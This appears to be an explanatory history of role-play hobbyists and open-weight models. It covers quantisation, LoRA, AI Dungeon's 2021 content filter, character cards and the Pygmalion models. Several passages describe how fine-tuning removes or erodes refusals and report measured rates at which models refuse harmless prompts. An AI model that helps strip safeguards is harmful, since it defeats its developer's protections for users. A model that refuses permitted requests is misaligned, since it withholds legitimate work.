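# How role-play hobbyists shaped the fine-tuning of open AI models and the removal of their refusals

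## Open-weight models and how they are changed after release

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Since 2019, people who use language models for role-play and interactive fiction (stories that a person and a program take turns writing) have built their own programs, training data and modified models, often because the commercial services they started on filtered what they wanted to write. They worked with several techniques now familiar to users of open-weight models, including ways to remove a model's trained tendency to decline requests. It is harder to establish how much of this they invented and how much they took from academic papers or other hobbyists.

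### From next-token prediction to an assistant that declines

A language model processes text as tokens, which are short pieces such as a common word, part of a rarer word or a punctuation mark. OpenAI's open-weight models gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b use a fixed vocabulary of 201,088 tokens, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). Given the text so far, the model computes the probability of each token in the vocabulary coming next. After "The knight drew his", most of the probability might fall on "sword", a little on "breath" and almost none on "spreadsheet". The program that runs the model picks one token using a rule called the sampler, adds it to the text and runs the model again, generating a chapter of a story one token at a time.

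The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The smaller gpt-oss model has 20.9 billion of them. Most are weights, the strengths of the connections between units in a neural network, which is where the term "open-weight" comes from.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, separate a very expensive first stage of training from a cheaper later one. In the first stage, pretraining, the developer runs the model over enormous quantities of text, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly whenever the predicted probabilities miss the token that came next. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives in roughly the same style and does not consistently answer or refuse questions.

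Few developers document the stages in full, but the Allen Institute for AI did so for its Olmo 3 models. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report in *Olmo 3* that base training of the 32-billion-parameter version took about 47 days on up to 1,024 data-centre processors, with most of that time spent on an initial run over 5.5 trillion tokens. Post-training took about 9 days. Ettinger and colleagues put the total cost at $2.75 million, assuming a rental price of $2 per processor-hour. Bengio and colleagues estimate that a leading system costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Home users cannot afford either sum, so they start from a model that someone else has paid to pretrain.

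Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. The Olmo 3 team trained theirs on worked examples of good responses, then on pairs of better and worse responses, and finally by reinforcement learning, which rewards desirable outputs. Models typically learn to refuse during this stage. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which follows the Olmo 3 recipe, reports 2.1 million worked examples, of which 10,957, about half of one per cent, come from one safety dataset, CoCoNot. This gives an idea of how late in training, and with how little data, a developer adds refusals. The small share does not prove that the refusals are shallow, since a few thousand examples can change a model considerably.

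Refusal training teaches a model to decline certain requests. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025), a paper from OpenAI, describes an older form in which the model learns to either comply fully or decline outright, depending on what the user seems to intend. The paper illustrates the weakness of this approach with a question about igniting a pyrotechnic charge from a distance. OpenAI's o3 model answered in full when the question read like an engineering exercise and declined when the wording was slightly more suspicious, although both versions asked for the same information. For GPT-5, OpenAI moved to scoring the answer instead of the request. The reward is a helpfulness score multiplied by a safety score, each between 0 and 1, so an unsafe answer gets no reward however helpful it is, while a partial answer or a useful redirection can still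 get some. OpenAI's safety categories include erotic content alongside illicit wrongdoing and privacy, so the same training that covers weapons advice also covers some kinds of fiction.

Refusal training also makes models refuse harmless requests. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) took harmful prompts, replaced the harmful words with innocent ones, and counted how often current open-weight models refused the innocent version. The rate ranged from 3.2% for Gemma-4-31B on one test set to 45.1% for gpt-oss-20b on another. These rates may be too high, because safety experts who checked the data endorsed only 65% of the "harmless" labels. They often disagreed because a softened or fictional prompt still seemed harmful to them. Fiction is full of such text, so role-players can object to refusals without wanting anything dangerous.

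### What a provider can and cannot take back

A hosted model runs on its provider's computers, and users reach it through a website, an app or a programming interface. The provider therefore keeps control after release. It can update the safety filters, revoke access, monitor usage or shut the system down, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026). These filters are separate programs that inspect the model's inputs and outputs, both of which the provider can log.

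Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, its developer cannot withdraw their copies. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and then restored the previous version after outside evaluators found the new one excessively flattering and prone to encourage self-harm. OpenAI cannot do the same for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that users were downloading more than 3 million times a month from Hugging Face, a site where developers publish models. In the model card published at release, OpenAI warned that determined attackers could fine-tune the gpt-oss models to bypass their refusals, and that it could then neither add safeguards nor revoke access.

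Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) observe in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a developer can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one. A hosting site can delist a model, which Bengio and colleagues consider a significant barrier to many casual users, but delisting does not remove copies that people have stored or uploaded elsewhere. Developers also lose track of what happens to their models. Historians of the hobby have the same problem, because no provider holds logs of what home users did. The evidence is mostly what those users chose to publish, plus download counts.

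People often call these models "open source", but this is usually wrong because most developers release the parameters and withhold the training data and code. An open-weight model can run on a user's own computer or on a company's servers. Many companies rent out access to the models they host and may filter them. Unlike with a closed model, a customer who dislikes the filter can use the same model through another company or run it at home.

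When someone downloads a model to a home computer, external filters either stay with the provider or come as an extra that Casper and colleagues call trivial to disable. Refusals are part of the download because they are in the model's parameters. A user who wants fewer of them has to find wording that gets past them or change the model.

### Fine-tuning, LoRA and quantisation

The most general way of changing a model is fine-tuning: further training of a finished model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Much of a developer's own post-training consists of it, and a downloader can carry on where the developer stopped, using romance novels, medical notes or logs of role-play. (Hobbyists also make merges, which combine the parameters or layers of existing models without new training.)

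Tse and colleagues note that fine-tuning on ordinary, benign data sets can unintentionally erode a model's refusals. Casper and colleagues report that people have also fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable safeguards. Since refusals can be lost either way, a role-play model that seldom declines is not in itself evidence that its maker set out to remove them.

Updating every parameter of a large model takes far more memory than running it. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, avoids most of that by training a small add-on and leaving the original parameters fixed. Most parameters sit in large grids of numbers, or matrices, and the model repeatedly multiplies some input *x* by such a matrix *W*. LoRA replaces *Wx* with

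*Wx* + *BAx*

and trains only *A* and *B*. If *W* has *k* rows and *d* columns, then *A* is *r* by *d* and *B* is *k* by *r*, where *r* is a small number of the trainer's choosing. Suppose *W* is 5,000 by 5,000, which makes 25 million parameters. With *r* = 8, *A* and *B* hold 40,000 each, about one three-hundredth of the original between them. *B* usually starts at zero, as *BaLoRA* (2026) explains in a recent restatement, so training begins from the unaltered model. Afterwards the trainer can add the product *BA* into *W*, and the altered model runs no slower than the old one.

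The saving grows when the trainer applies the add-on to only some of the matrices. For GPT-3, with its 175 billion parameters, *LoRA* (2021) reports up to 10,000 times fewer trainable parameters but only a threefold cut in training memory, because the frozen model must stay in memory while the add-on trains.

Quantisation deals with that remaining cost by storing each parameter in fewer bits. At the usual 16 bits, or 2 bytes, a model with 13 billion parameters needs

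13 billion × 2 bytes = 26 GB,

before it has read a word. *RAMP* (2026) lists exactly this case, Meta's Llama 2 13B, as too large for a consumer graphics card with 24 GB. At 4 bits the sum becomes

13 billion × 0.5 bytes = 6.5 GB.

A model that once needed a data-centre card with, for example, 80 GB of memory now fits on a gaming card with room to spare. *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs* (2026) uses the same step to run current models on consumer cards with 16 or 32 GB.

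Actual files are somewhat larger than the calculated size. The software that *Towards Green AI* (2026) describes packs two 4-bit values into each byte, but it also stores scale factors that turn those coarse values back into usable numbers. One 16-bit scale for every 64 parameters adds a quarter of a bit per parameter, which brings the 13-billion-parameter model to about 6.9 GB. The model also needs working memory for the text it has already processed. For very long texts, this can exceed the memory needed for the weights, according to *Sometimes Painful but Certainly Promising* (2025). Role-players run out of memory sooner than people who ask short questions, because their stories continue for weeks.

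Rounding reduces quality somewhat. *RAMP* reports that the better 4-bit methods keep near-full performance on many tasks, and *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs* accepts only formats that lose no more than 2 to 4 percentage points of accuracy. However, benchmark accuracy is a poor guide to the quality of a model's prose, which is what role-players notice. Laboratories have since adopted rounding too. OpenAI released the gpt-oss models with most of their parameters already at 4.25 bits, so the smaller one runs in 16 GB of memory, whereas storing it at 16 bits would take about 42 GB. The largest open-weight models are still too large to run at home, and Tse and colleagues expect that only well-resourced actors can serve and fine-tune them.

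### Role-players, other hobbyists and the question of credit

Role-players and writers of interactive fiction want a model that stays in character, remembers the plot and does not interrupt the story to refuse. The wider local-model hobby includes anyone who runs models on their own hardware, whether for privacy, programming or tinkering. Academic researchers publish methods and measurements. Laboratories such as OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba supply the models that everyone else alters, and hosting sites such as Hugging Face store the modified versions. Many of the models a newcomer finds there come from redistributors, accounts that repackage other people's modified models in formats that are easy to run.

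Role-players and local-model hobbyists are different groups, though writers on the subject tend to treat them as one. The best usage data come from *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and Clark, 2026), which analysed 100 trillion tokens of traffic through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many hosted models. Open models accounted for about 30% of the tokens, and role-play for about 52% of that open-model share, against 15 to 20% for programming. Role-play is clearly a common use of open-weight models. But OpenRouter counts calls to companies' servers, so the role-players in its data may never have downloaded a model, and people who run models at home may use them only to write code. The figures show demand for role-play but give little evidence of who built the tools or modified the models.

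Role-players may have originated a technique, popularised it, or merely passed it on. They originated it if the earliest dated public version came from them. They popularised it if somebody else had it first but few people used it until role-players' tools or models spread it further. They merely passed it on if it was already spreading and they were one channel among several. Dates can often settle whether role-players originated a technique. Telling popularising from passing on is harder, because it depends on what would have happened without them. The most useful evidence is the diffusion lag, the time between a technique's first public appearance and its routine use by another group, and whether use picked up before or after role-players adopted it.

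The surviving record is also biased. Papers carry dates and names, but a technique worked out in a chat room may leave no trace until a researcher writes it up, so counts of inventions favour academics. Download figures favour hobbyists because they cover publicly released models and not laboratories' internal work. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) says that proprietary developers frequently adopt techniques from open-weight models and that open work draws on closed systems. This makes it plausible that hobbyists influenced laboratories, but the report's use of "open-weight" also covers work by universities and companies.

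LoRA is a convenient case for trying the test. Its inventors published the method and a Microsoft code package in June 2021, so role-players did not originate it. *S-LoRA* (2023) reports that people had made hundreds of thousands of LoRA add-ons by November 2023, so the method took at most 29 months to spread. That count covers image models as well as language models and does not separate hobbyists from companies, so it cannot show that role-players popularised LoRA. On this evidence alone, the strongest claim we could make is that they "passed it on".

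## Content filters on hosted games and the move to home computers, 2019 to 2022

AI Dungeon, the game that introduced many people to writing fiction with a language model, first ran on an open-weight model, the full 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2. OpenAI released that model in November 2019, and Latitude, a startup in Utah, launched the text adventure a month later. The player typed an action or a line of dialogue, the model wrote what happened next, and the story continued for as long as the player liked. Nick Walton, Latitude's co-founder, told the regional magazine Utah Business that a player could hand a dragon a pastry and end up opening a bakery with the dragon.

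The game grew quickly, but accounts of its early growth differ. Wired, in *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* (2021), reports 100,000 players in the first month. Utah Business reports the same number in the first week, and more than a million players six weeks later. Stories stayed private unless a player chose to share them. One player told Wired they had written more than a million words with the game, including poetry, *Twilight Zone* parodies and erotic adventures.

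The game wrote sexual content from the start. Some players valued the model's fluency with it, while others complained that stories turned sexual when they had not intended it, for example when they tried to mount a dragon. Within days of launch, Walton acknowledged that players had sent him examples that made them uncomfortable. In the early months, players also reported that the game sometimes wrote children into sexual scenes. Latitude added an optional "safe mode", which hid suggestions containing certain words. Some players found that this improved the erotica, because the model used more analogies and euphemisms.

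In July 2020 Latitude gave paying subscribers a version of AI Dungeon called Dragon, which ran on GPT-3, OpenAI's new and much larger model. OpenAI hosted GPT-3, so Latitude sent it the player's text and paid for the continuation. This let OpenAI set conditions on the game, which it could not do while the game ran on GPT-2. At first it set few. It made most customers use its filters for profanity, hate speech and sexual content, but exempted Latitude. AI Dungeon therefore offered unusually free access to GPT-3, and people used it to test the model as well as to write stories.

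### Sums worked out in character

GPT-3 was poor at arithmetic when asked for an answer directly. According to Gwern's *NN Inner Monologue* (2021), AI Dungeon players and other early users found in July 2020 that the model could solve problems it otherwise got wrong if they had a fictional character work through them aloud, one step at a time.

The likely explanation follows from how these models generate text. A model that must give the answer at once has only the computation behind the next few tokens to find it. If the character first writes down an intermediate result, that result becomes part of the text the model reads before the next step, and serves as scratch paper. Gwern offers a simple calculation of why this matters. If a problem has *n* steps and the model gets each one right with probability *p*, the chance of getting them all right is *pⁿ*. With five steps,

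0.90⁵ ≈ 0.59, and 0.99⁵ ≈ 0.95.

A modest improvement on each step therefore makes a large difference to the final answer. The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the model never corrects one, so it is only a rough guide.

The first-hand evidence is scattered, and much of it is anonymous. Gwern's *'inner monologue (AI)' directory* lists screenshots from the video-game board of the forum 4chan. In one thread, players talked to Holo, a wolf character from Japanese fiction. In another, they did arithmetic inside a scenario from the visual novel *Katawa Shoujo*. The directory also lists two tweets from 17 July 2020, which help establish the date.

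Zachary Robertson's *You Can Probably Amplify GPT3 Directly* (2020) is a fuller account. Robertson used AI Dungeon to make GPT-3 add up a list of numbers, splitting the job between two sessions of the game, one to take the first number off the list and the other to keep a running total. It worked after several mistakes, and the full run needed two "re-rolls", in which Robertson discarded a non-answer and had the model try again. Robertson called the idea "un-original" and thought a patient person could reproduce the results in an hour, but one reader who pasted in the opening question got a useless reply.

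The players had noticed a real effect but had not measured it. They shared their successes without counting their failures, and when a player who knows the right answer re-rolls until it appears, the result depends partly on the player's arithmetic.

A team at Google published measurements about 18 months later, in January 2022, in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022). They put eight solved problems before each new question and compared examples that gave only the answers with examples that also gave the reasoning in ordinary sentences. They tested this on five sets of maths word problems and several families of models. On GSM8K, the hardest set for the models, written-out reasoning more than doubled the success rate of the largest versions of GPT-3 and of Google's PaLM, which had up to 540 billion parameters. On the easiest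 one-step problems, it helped very little or made results worse.

Wei and colleagues also tested other explanations. Having the model print a row of dots before answering, to give it more tokens in which to compute, did no better than the ordinary prompt. Reasoning placed after the answer did not help either, which suggests that the model was using the steps and had not merely been reminded of relevant facts. Examples by three different writers all worked, though not equally well. The gains appeared only in models of roughly 100 billion parameters, a limit that players using a single large model could hardly have found. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical reasoning.

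In the April 2026 article *How 4chan Gamers Accidentally Invented AI "Reasoning"*, Alex Reisner, a staff writer at *The Atlantic*, credits the players with the technique. He summarises the article as showing that the industry is "just copying a trick" from 2020. Gwern makes the weaker claim that several groups rediscovered it, which fits the evidence better. Academics reached it separately. Wei and colleagues cite work from 2017 that trained models to write out intermediate steps. The 2022 survey *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* describes how Nye and colleagues had tried "scratchpads" for intermediate computation before the Google paper, both in fine-tuning and with examples in the prompt.

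One possible link is a 2021 paper on prompt programming by Reynolds and McDonell. Gwern's directory lists it among the early work on inner monologue. The Google team also cite it, but in a passage about how much results vary with the choice of examples. This is not enough to show that the idea travelled from the players to Google.

By the test used here, the players originated the prompting version of the technique, because theirs is the earliest dated public example, but not the general idea of having a model write out its steps. There is no good evidence that they popularised the technique among researchers. The 18 months is therefore the gap between two discoveries. It would measure how long the technique took to spread only if someone could show that the second discovery depended on the first.

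### The filter of April 2021

In February 2021 Walton told Utah Business that Latitude would rather give players ways to avoid unwanted content than restrict what they wrote. Two months later, the company restricted what players could write, under pressure from its supplier.

OpenAI said that a new monitoring system showed some players prompting the game to generate sexual scenes involving children, and that it asked Latitude to act immediately. "This is not the future for AI that any of us want," its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in a statement. Latitude says in AI Dungeon's *OpenAI and Filters*, published later, that it learned early in 2021 that players were publishing such stories and opened the discussion with OpenAI itself. The two accounts may both be true. Latitude agreed with the ban that followed but objected to the terms, which were to build its own filter in a very short time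 or adopt OpenAI's, which also excluded sex between adults and the fantasy violence common in adventure games. Latitude built its own, and says that the risk of a shutdown was real.

On 26 April Latitude switched on a test version of the filter without telling players. Some found their stories blocked by the message "The AI doesn't know what to say" and began to guess why. The next day Latitude said in a blog post that the filter was for sexual content involving minors, including fantasy characters, and that it would review the stories the filter flagged. This included private stories. Latitude added on the chat service Discord that if a flag looked correct, moderators "may look at the user's other stories", as Vice reported in *Text Adventure Game Community In Chaos Over Moderators Reading Their Erotica*.

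The filter worked badly. It flagged the phrase "8-year-old laptop". One player showed Vice a story about a ballerina with a twisted ankle, which the filter had flagged just after a swear word. The filter also stopped the same player, in the role of a mother, from hugging her children goodbye before work. Other users posted screenshots of material that the filter should have caught but didn't.

A security failure became public in the same week. Between 15 and 19 April one person had used a flaw in Latitude's systems to reach players' stories, and then reported it. Latitude fixed the flaw promptly but, as it concedes in *2021 API Vulnerability*, took too long to tell anyone, and the person published the details. Players thus learned almost at once that staff might read their private stories and that a stranger had already downloaded several hundred thousand of them. (A separate data incident,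 involving a contractor for one of Latitude's partners, came out at about the same time, and people often confuse the two.)

Players cancelled subscriptions, or said they had, and tried to lower the game's ratings. Its score on Google's app store, once as high as 4.8, had dropped to 2.6 about three weeks later. An unofficial Discord server was so busy that the moderators closed it for a while so they could sleep.

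### How much of the writing was sexual

The most quoted figure from the episode comes from the player who found the flaw, who analysed 188,000 downloaded adventures and told Wired that 31% contained words suggesting they were sexually explicit. Vice cited a security researcher who had published a report on the flaw and who estimated that about a third of adventures were explicit and about half were marked "not safe for work". The two outlets were almost certainly describing the same person's work, so Vice's report does not independently confirm Wired's.

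The figure has other weaknesses. A word count includes innocent uses of the words and misses euphemisms. The adventures came from four days in one month, and the person who did the count was a critic of Latitude's new policy. The count also doesn't separate the player's words from the model's, and the model was known to generate sexual text unprompted.

The 31% is a share of adventures, not of players or of the time they spent. The 188,000 adventures were only a sample of the several hundred thousand downloaded from those four days, so players were creating at least 47,000 a day. According to OpenAI's website, the game had more than 20,000 players a day. If both numbers are about right, the average player started two or more adventures daily, and many must have been short or soon abandoned. An abandoned opening counts as much in the 31% as a story that someone kept up for months. The figure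 still supports the conclusion that sexual fiction was a common use of the game, not the habit of a few players. It doesn't show how many of these stories involved minors, the only kind the filter was meant to stop.

### The case for the filter and the case against it

Few of the angry players defended the banned content. OpenAI and Latitude had a simple case for filtering it, because their computers were producing sexual material about children, some players were publishing it, and no company is obliged to provide that service. The game could produce such scenes without being asked, so a working filter would also have protected players who did not want to see them.

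The company also had a reason to have people review flagged stories, since even a fairly good filter can be wrong about most of what it flags. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1 story in 200 breaks the rule, and that a filter catches 9 in 10 of those and wrongly flags 1 in 50 of the rest. Out of 10,000 stories, it would flag 45 correctly and 199 wrongly, so about four in five flags would be mistakes. If nobody reads the flagged stories, the company either bans innocent people or ignores the filter.

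Players replied that they had written these stories believing nobody would read them. One used the game to explore sexual interests that his wife did not share. A player who went by CabbieCat, who described the game as an "excellent therapeutic tool", compared the change to learning of a hidden camera in the bedroom. Another wrote on Discord that almost everyone might accept the current ban, but it was hard to invest in a product whose rules could keep expanding.

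Latitude later conceded much of this. According to AI Dungeon, the first filter automatically and wrongly banned some players. Players also discovered unsafe material in the text Latitude had used to fine-tune the game's model. Latitude removed the material and trained a new model, then found that OpenAI's base model had also learned from unsafe text. The game had therefore kept producing forbidden scenes by itself, and Latitude had banned some players for passages the model wrote. The company stopped reading players' stories in August 2021, apologised, and changed its main AI supplier.

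### Where the players went

Those who left went mainly to NovelAI, HoloAI and KoboldAI. NovelAI drew attention first. Utah Business reported that NovelAI's Discord server grew from nothing to more than 6,000 members within days of Latitude's announcement, before there was any product to try. Joining a chat server is free, so the number measures interest rather than departures. NovelAI opened a public beta in June 2021 using GPT-Neo, an open-weight model outside OpenAI's control.

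NovelAI was still a hosted subscription service, and its users depended on a company's promises. But NovelAI had its own copy of the model's weights, so no supplier could threaten to cut it off, as OpenAI could with Latitude.

KoboldAI, an open-source program, let people write stories with models they had downloaded, either on their own machines or on Google's computers through Colab, a service used in a web browser. It had fewer features than its paid rivals, but on a home computer the stories stayed on the writer's own disk, where no moderator could read them. No company could ban the writer or change the model partway through a story.

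Moving from a hosted game to a model at home also removed all the content restrictions, which it often does not do today. AI Dungeon's filter was part of Latitude's service, and GPT-Neo was a base model without refusal training, so someone who ran it at home had no refusals to remove.

Players who moved to home computers had to use weaker models. GPT-3 would have needed 350 GB of memory at 16 bits per parameter, and OpenAI did not offer it for download in any case. GPT-2 needs about 3 GB, and the free models that hobbyists could run in 2021 were much closer to that size. One veteran player had called the jump in storytelling with GPT-3 "heavenly", and people who moved to a home model gave up most of that improvement. They presumably lost the arithmetic trick as well, since Wei and colleagues found no benefit from written-out reasoning in small models. Some users accepted these losses, which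 indicates how much they valued privacy and control, but nobody knows how many did.

### The same quarrel at Character.AI

Character.AI opened to the public on 16 September 2022. Its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel de Freitas, had worked on Google's conversational model LaMDA. Users wrote descriptions of characters, often from games and television, and published the characters for others to talk to. The service blocked sexually explicit replies, and users soon complained about the filter.

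Character.AI users were still complaining in 2024. One wrote on the service's Reddit forum that they sometimes couldn't kiss or even hug a chatbot "husband". Others objected that characters constantly flirted with them unprompted. A popular joke was that the service turned everything into flirtation and then censored affection. AI Dungeon had earlier done something similar, writing sex scenes for people who only wanted to ride a dragon. Some users thought the panic was overdone and advised patience, or used another service for explicit scenes.

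The argument for filtering was stronger here in one respect, because children used the service. One poster had found their six-year-old sister using it. Many users thought the company should instead keep children out and leave adults alone.

Unlike Latitude, Character.AI controlled its own model. No outside supplier had forced the filter on it, so changing suppliers could not remove the filter. Users could copy their character descriptions but not the model that played the characters, and some dissatisfied users turned to Pygmalion, an open-weight replacement.

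## Character cards and models trained for role-play, from 2022

People who left Character.AI needed somewhere to keep their characters and a model to play them, so hobbyists created a file format called the character card and a family of models called Pygmalion.

A character card is an image file, usually a PNG portrait, that also contains structured text about a fictional character. PNG files can store text that ordinary image viewers ignore. A person browsing a sharing site sees a drawing of a wizard, while a chat program reads the wizard's name, history and way of talking from the same file. This makes cards easy to share but hard to inspect. *Character Cards as Community-Evolved Persona Specification*, by persona-garden-patch, notes that people must extract the text from the image before they can read it, and that tools for comparing versions of a file work poorly on images.

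### From card to prompt

The first version of the format had six fields, according to Chatbot Manager's *V2 AI Character Cards, Additions to V1* (2025). The table shows each field for an invented character and how SillyTavern, a free chat program built around cards, uses it.

| Field | Text on the card | What the program does with it |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Marta | Sends it with every request and puts it before each of her lines |
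| Description | Marta, 61, repairs clocks in a harbour town. She is deaf in one ear and denies it. | Sends it with every request |
| Personality | Patient, dry, proud of her work | Sends it with every request |
| Scenario | A customer has brought in a clock that stopped during a storm. | Sends it with every request |
| First message | Marta tips the clock and salt water runs out. "Who keeps a clock in a boat?" | Opens the chat with it |
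| Example dialogue | Asked whether a repair will be ready by Friday, Marta says, "Some Friday." | Sends it until the chat needs the space |

The model only continues text and has no separate input for a character, so the program has to write the card out as text. Suppose a user called Ines replies that the clock was her father's. The program writes out Marta's description, personality and scenario, then the example dialogue, the greeting and Ines's message, and ends with Marta's name and a colon. The most likely continuation is something a proud, slightly deaf clock repairer would say. Cards use placeholders for the user's name, which the program fills in, so the same file works for any user.

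The program sends all of this again for every reply, so a long card leaves less room for the story. SillyTavern's *Character Design* gives the example of a model that can process 2,048 tokens at once, the limit of the early Pygmalion models. A 1,000-token character takes up about half of that, and if a good reply takes 200 or 300 tokens, the rest has room for only about three exchanges. The role-play platform Janitor AI now advises creators, in *The Basics*, to keep a character's permanent text under 2,500 tokens, which is more than those early models could process at once.

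Lorebooks save some of this space. A lorebook is a set of background facts, each with its own keywords, and the program adds a fact to the prompt only when one of its keywords appears in the recent conversation. Marta's lorebook might have an entry with the keyword "lighthouse" and the text "The Fenner Point lighthouse has been dark since its keeper vanished in 1974. Marta still winds his watch." As long as Ines talks about her father, this entry stays out of the prompt. Once she mentions the lighthouse, the program adds the entry and Marta can react to it. A hundred entries of 60 tokens each would take up 6,000 tokens, about three times what an early model could process, but a message that triggers two of them adds only 120.

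The mechanism ordinarily matches words, not meanings, so if Ines writes "the old tower on the rocks", she triggers no entry. SillyTavern's *World Info* also warns that the program does not send the keywords to the model, so each entry has to make sense alone, and that the model may ignore an entry even when it is included. Writers have found more playful uses for the mechanism, such as an entry that can trigger at random, so that naming an Elder God has a 1% chance of waking it.

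### Three versions of the format

SillyTavern began in February 2023 as a copy of version 1.2.8 of TavernAI, an earlier card-based program that SillyTavern's *License and credits* attributes to a developer called Humi. More than 300 people have since contributed to SillyTavern, many of them volunteers who work on it as a hobby. The project does not accept donations.

The first version of the card let its author describe a character but gave little control over the conversation. Version 2 added instructions that the program places after the chat history, where they tend to influence the reply more. It also added alternative greetings and notes for the human reader that the model does not see. A Version 2 card can contain its own lorebook, which the specification calls a "character book" to distinguish it from a "world book" that several characters share. According to SillyCard's *Silly Tavern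 character card fields (4/5)*, the purpose was to spare people from fetching a second file.

Version 3 added extra images (such as different facial expressions), greetings for group chats, and finer rules for lorebooks, such as holding an entry back until the chat has run for a certain number of turns. motioneffector's *Format Compatibility* documents a software library for making Version 3 cards that, by default, also writes a Version 2 copy into the same image so that older programs can still open it. This matters because the format has no owner who could make every program update at once, and a card that only half the programs could read would be much less useful to share.

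People posted their cards on sites such as Character Hub, now Chub AI. Different programs used different card formats, and the tool *Create, edit and convert to and from popular AI character formats easily* converts between those of Character.AI, Pygmalion, TavernAI and a fourth program. Automatic conversion is only practical when formats hold much the same information, so by then hobbyists had more or less agreed on what a character consists of.

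### Pygmalion and its training layout

A base model can follow a card reasonably well, because a description followed by dialogue looks like a play script. It should do better if its training included thousands of examples in that exact format. PygmalionAI, a group of role-play enthusiasts, fine-tuned models on this principle.

One of them, Pygmalion 7B, started from Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA. Its prompts begin with a few sentences about the character, followed by a start marker, the conversation so far, the user's latest line and the character's name. According to the model's documentation on Hugging Face, this is the "usual" format, and the usual chat programs should already handle it. A program only had to insert the card's fields into this layout for the model to recognise the prompt. SillyTavern still asks card authors to put the same start marker before each example dialogue.

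PygmalionAI intended Pygmalion 7B only for fictional conversation, did not fine-tune it to be safe, and warned that it might produce lewd or offensive text unprompted. LLaMA, like GPT-Neo, had no refusals to remove. Pygmalion 7B was weak at other work, solving fewer than 5% of the problems in GSM8K, the maths questions that Google's researchers had used to test written-out reasoning.

Because of Meta's licence, PygmalionAI published only files that had to be combined with Meta's original parameters to produce the finished model. Other people combined them and uploaded complete copies, so the hobby already had redistributors by then.

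### PIPPA, a dataset of volunteers' chats

To train its models, the group needed a lot of role-play, and much of what existed was on Character.AI. In December 2022 the group began asking users to donate their conversations. *PIPPA* (Gosling and Dale, 2023) describes how a volunteer known only as 0x000011b wrote a script that ran on the Character.AI website and extracted a user's chats and the descriptions of the characters. The user then sent these to a central server and could choose to keep them out of any public release. The script stopped working when Character.AI changed its site.

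The public dataset has 25,940 conversations with 1,254 characters. Gosling and Dale at one point give its size as 1,049,015 "dialogue sessions", but this must be the number of messages, since they report an average of about 40 messages per conversation. Anime, fantasy and action are the most common character categories, which they attribute to their own community's tastes. The characters' messages were usually longer than the people's.

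The average hides a very uneven spread. The median conversation has 10 messages and the longest has 11,491. Half of the conversations, about 12,970, are therefore no longer than 10 messages each, and together they can hold at most

12,970 × 10 = 129,700 messages,

or about 12% of the total. At least 87% of the text comes from the longer half, so a model trained on all of it learns mostly from the most devoted users.

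Gosling and Dale also admit that they did not check the submissions exhaustively, so quality varies and some material may be unsuitable. They tried to remove personal details but expect that some remain. They know when each user submitted a log but not when the conversation took place, so it is impossible to follow how Character.AI's model changed over time.

Gosling and Dale call the dataset "partially synthetic" because a model wrote the characters' side of the conversations. Pygmalion appealed to people who disliked Character.AI's filter, yet its training data included replies that had got past that filter. The volunteers had in effect used a company's hosted model to train an open-weight one to role-play. They gave permission for the use of their own logs, but Gosling and Dale mention no permission from Character.AI.

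### What the hobbyists borrowed and what others borrowed from them

Academic researchers had already paired a description of a speaker with that speaker's dialogue. Gosling and Dale cite Persona-Chat, from 2018, and LIGHT, a 2019 collection of conversations set in a fantasy text adventure. They argue that Persona-Chat suits casual conversation more than role-play and that LIGHT is tied to one kind of setting. PIPPA uses the same pairing but covers more kinds of character, and its dialogue came from people playing for their own enjoyment instead of paid crowdworkers.

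Yinhe Zheng, who revised the PIPPA paper and is thanked in it for guidance, was the lead author of a 2019 paper on giving dialogue models different personalities. The hobby therefore drew directly on academic experience, at least by the time the PIPPA paper was being written. This is not enough to conclude that Pygmalion's original layout also came from academic work.

The card's contents probably derive more from Character.AI. The company's form for creating a character has a greeting, descriptions and a longer definition that can include example conversations. The donated logs contain placeholders for the user's and character's names, written in double curly brackets, and SillyTavern uses the same ones. Identical punctuation is much less likely to be a coincidence than a shared idea such as a greeting. The people making cards had often been Character.AI users, so they most likely brought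 the convention with them. The hobbyists do seem to have originated the portable file, which put a whole character inside a picture that any compatible program could open.

Keyword lore was not unique to cards either. NovelAI, the subscription service that attracted many former AI Dungeon players, also inserts entries by keyword and can read a lorebook embedded in a PNG. persona-garden-patch's description of the lorebook as the card's most distinctive contribution therefore seems overstated.

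The main evidence that character cards influenced mainstream products is that the two are similar. Developers of ordinary chatbots put a system prompt, a block of standing instructions, ahead of the user's conversation, and a card does much the same job. SillyTavern compares its cards to ChatGPT's GPTs and to the bots on Poe, which are custom assistants that users set up with their own instructions. The comparison is fair, but it doesn't show whether anyone at OpenAI had looked at a card. If OpenAI was following an example, Character.AI, a well-known company with a public gallery of user-made bots, is at least as plausible a source. *A Large-Scale Analysis of Public-Facing, Community-Built Chatbots on Character.AI* (Lee and Joseph, 2026) likens the GPTs to Character.AI.

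Persona-garden-patch also compares character cards with the files that some developers now use to give coding agents a stable personality. It attributes the likeness to parallel evolution, in which people with the same problem reached similar answers. This seems right, although people later added links between the two. For example, MegaNova's *Exporting Characters as SOUL.md* advertises a tool that turns a character into one of these agent files.

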